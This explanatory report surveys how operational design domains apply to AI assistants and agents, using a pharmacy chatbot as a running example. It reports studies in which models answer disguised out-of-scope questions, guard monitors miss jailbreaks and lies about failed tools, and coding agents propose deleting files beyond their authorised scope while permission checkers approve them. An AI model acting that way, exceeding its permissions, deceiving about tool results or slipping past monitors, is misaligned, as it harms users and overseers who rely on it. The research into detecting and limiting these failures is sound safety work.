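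A model's training may also cover a subject without covering how to behave when that subject comes up. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it on much smaller collections of examples that show which requests to answer and how. The text used in the first stage may include many articles about forged prescriptions even if the second stage has no example of a customer asking for help with one.

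Text also has no scale like millimetres of rain on which to measure a buffer. Translating a question about a painkiller into Swahili changes almost every word but not the correct answer, while replacing "adult" with "child" changes only one word and may make the old answer dangerous.

### One domain for each use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes defining an ODD for general-purpose models and agents. Most audits examine a model's general properties without considering where people will use it. Khlaaf argues that this makes the risks impossible to assess, because there are too many possible applications, and that developers should therefore assess the risks of each intended use separately. Aviation authorities similarly approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

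Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories. The table applies them to an invented example, an assistant that answers customers' questions on a pharmacy's website.

| Category | What it covers | Pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, from a list of 17 such as law, finance and human health | Human health: questions about non-prescription medicines |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, supervises or is affected by the system | Customers, the people they buy for, and the pharmacist on duty |
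| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as data, model or interface | Typed questions, the model, and the database of package leaflets |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability and language | Age, pregnancy, and customers who write in a second language |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money or equipment | Customers' health data and the pharmacy's licence |

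Assessors go through the categories and record each hazard they find. One entry for the pharmacy might describe a customer who asks for a dose of paracetamol without mentioning that it is for a small child. The vector is the typed question, the protected characteristic is age, and the possible effect is liver failure. Khlaaf grades severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The assessors might rate this hazard 1C, then lower it to 1E by requiring the assistant to ask for the patient's age before it gives any dose.

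The letter, which stands for likelihood, is the weak part of the rating. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to future research, because a machine-learning model's design determines how the model learns but not what it learns. The pharmacy would have to estimate the frequency from tests, because without them the E in 1E would be a guess.

The taxonomy is also more useful for finding hazards than for marking a boundary. Its "human health" category covers both a question about ibuprofen and a request to diagnose a lump. The pharmacy needs a limit comparable to the drone's specified altitude of 20 to 50 metres, such as a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of question.

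### Scope, buffer and refusal

Suppose the pharmacy declares that the assistant may answer questions from adults about their own use of non-prescription medicines. Asking whether to take ibuprofen with food is inside this scope. Asking whether to take it with prescribed blood pressure tablets is just outside, and could belong to a buffer zone, where the assistant quotes the leaflet's general warning and passes the question to the pharmacist. Asking for a diagnosis of a rash is further out, so the assistant refuses and suggests a doctor.

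*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that systems refuse or redirect requests beyond their declared scope, even when the model could answer correctly, because a correct answer may still breach regulations or professional rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that for high-stakes uses, an assistant that asks for clarification or abstains is better than one that is confidently wrong.

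Refusal is a convenient fallback for a chatbot because, unlike a moving vehicle, it can stop at once. But refusal is not always a minimal risk condition. For example, a parent whose child has just swallowed a packet of tablets needs an emergency number, and a bare refusal would waste time.

In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a fast classifier to decide whether a question is in scope. A slower language model makes the final decision only when the classifier is uncertain. The classifier comes from a commercial dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day.

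Shaheen and Mendelson built a classifier that needs only in-scope examples. It learns which internal features of a language model tend to follow one another from layer to layer, and flags text that produces unusual sequences. With a small model, it separated newsgroup posts from four other collections, including film reviews, with an AUROC of 92% to 99%. On short requests where the permitted scope covered 150 narrow purposes, the AUROC was 74% with the small model and 84% with a larger one.

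Some of the classifier's supposed errors on news articles were arguably correct. When the permitted topic was business, it accepted a report on Intel's profits that the dataset had labelled as technology. A pharmacy would have the same difficulty classifying a customer's question about whether vitamins help with tiredness, because it concerns both a product and a symptom.

### Whether models keep to a declared scope

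Many companies rely on the model itself to respect a scope that they describe in its instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler, each with permitted and forbidden behaviour. For every assistant they prepared 50 in-scope questions in English and used 3,351 out-of-scope exam questions on subjects such as mathematics. They then had a language model disguise each exam question as something the assistant might normally handle, while keeping its content. The results in English include:

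| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Two of the models kept to their scope well, so the task is feasible. All five date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Models also tended to fail more often after a first failure. As a human-resources helper, Llama refused 69% of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 3% after it had answered one. This is a reason to put the scope check in a separate classifier that does not receive the model's earlier answers.

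Lei and colleagues also tried following each question with a reminder to focus on the original instructions. Llama then refused 85% of disguised questions and still accepted 98% of in-scope ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, the same reminder raised refusals of disguised questions from 37% to 94% but cut acceptance of in-scope questions from 97% to 57%.

The test measures whether an assistant stays within its scope, which is little evidence of whether it causes harm. A bank's assistant that solves a mathematics problem has broken its rules without hurting anyone. Lei and colleagues treat such answers as a sign that the company has lost control of the assistant. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the same models also gave dangerous answers more often.

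### Unfamiliar wording and unsafe behaviour

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, studied guard models, which are classifiers that read a conversation and flag anything unsafe. Commercial guard models are trained on so many examples that it is hard to find a kind of failure absent from their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations and held out seven kinds of failure for testing. These included jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), extreme flattery, insecure code, and lies about whether a software tool had worked.

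With the threshold set so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations caused a false alarm, the guard model caught 91% of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation but, on average, only 38.8% of unfamiliar kinds. Adding two OOD scores, Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, raised that average to 45.7%. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns the words low probability.

The OOD scores therefore caught some unsafe behaviour that the guard model missed, and detection of jailbreaks rose from 46% to 70%. But with both scores added, the monitor still caught less than 3% of conversations with insecure code or deception about tools. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so one false sentence about a failed tool barely changes it.

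Unusual wording alone also caused false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them, but the monitor flagged 98.4% when it also used Mahalanobis distance. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% and left the detection of unsafe behaviour unchanged. A developer who knows which harmless inputs are missing can therefore fix the problem with little extra data, though there may be many other languages, dialects and specialist vocabularies to add.

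*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained only on safe requests to AI assistants, about 40,000 in total, that treats anything sufficiently different as a threat. When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one collection, it also flagged 2% of safe requests, compared with 52% for the best competing system. However, the offensive examples were social media posts and the safe ones were instructions to an assistant, so the detector may have partly learned to tell posts from instructions. On a set of harmful instructions, which look more like the safe ones, the better version of the detector flagged 59% of safe requests when set to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

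An alarm that the overall stream of requests has changed is similarly ambiguous. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that its alarms respond to a larger share of harmful requests as well as to new wording, and that its test did not measure whether the classifier had become less accurate. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead applies OOD methods to the model's answers, to flag incorrect ones. Flagging errors is closer to what Guérin and colleagues recommend for vision systems.

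### Agents that act beyond their task

An agent can delete files or restart services as well as write text, so it can do immediate damage if it acts outside its scope. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied three programming agents: Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each has an automatic permission checker, usually another language model, that approves or blocks proposed actions so that the user does not have to. The researchers gave the agents 128 routine tasks, such as deleting old files, with a known set of objects that each agent was allowed to change.

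The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one case, a user asked an agent to remove old files from a range of projects without specifying whose, and the agent proposed deleting somebody else's files. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the scope, for example that the agent was allowed to delete only Alex's files for one named component in the development area. With this sentence, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of the same 132 actions, compared with 67% to 92% without it. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Stronger models and more information about the files did not reliably help until the scope was stated.

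The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with a stated scope, whereas 91 of the original 384 runs had ended with an out-of-scope change. If the runs were independent, the true rate with a stated scope would be at most about 0.8%. But the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, so the stated scope was complete and correct. Real users will forget some restrictions, and the experiment does not show how the agents would handle an incomplete scope.

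In one test, Codex's checker rated 76 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, almost always on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. Blocking an action can leave a task half finished. Qwen Code reached the correct final state in only 49% of its new runs, partly because the system denied its repeated attempts to write to a memory file.

An agent that looks for security flaws in websites has a different domain for every job, because the websites it may attack change. A company therefore cannot define the agent's domain by writing one scope for all tasks. *ScopeJudge* (2026) tested eight language models as judges of such agents. When given only a fixed policy, seven of the eight caught almost no out-of-scope actions. When the judges could also read the user's request, they caught 60% to 94%.

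### Can a general model have an ODD?

Khlaaf argues for a declared domain because a safety claim, such as a failure rate, always refers to some set of conditions. If the pharmacy's assistant gives 1 wrong answer in 1,000 to questions about non-prescription medicines, that rate is not evidence about its answers on chemotherapy. By this argument, a developer who has not declared what a system is for has nothing to test it against. Khlaaf also does not think that anyone should first have to work out how to evaluate a model for all conceivable tasks.

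The opposing argument is that a general-purpose model is valuable because nobody has listed its uses in advance. Seventeen fields with 20 uses each would require 340 risk assessments, and a new version of the model could make them all out of date. Customers would also find unlisted uses. On this view, developers should leave the inputs open and limit what the system can do.

Limits on tools are the most convincing form of buffer for a general-purpose agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* advises developers to give each tool an explicit contract that states what the tool does and how it can fail. If an agent's account can change only one user's files, the agent cannot delete a colleague's, even if both the agent and the system that checks its actions misread the request. A tether similarly protects people near a drone by physically limiting where it can fly.

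An assistant without any tools can still tell a parent to give a child an adult dose of medicine. Preventing that requires a limit on what the model says and a monitor to enforce it. Feng and colleagues' guard model missed most unfamiliar kinds of unsafe behaviour, so limiting behaviour does not remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Khlaaf asks for a domain for each use, not for the whole model. The pharmacy can declare one, and so can a user who gives an agent a single task, but the company behind an open chatbot probably cannot. The company can still show that the chatbot has no means to move money or delete files, but it has much less basis for claiming that the chatbot's answers are safe.
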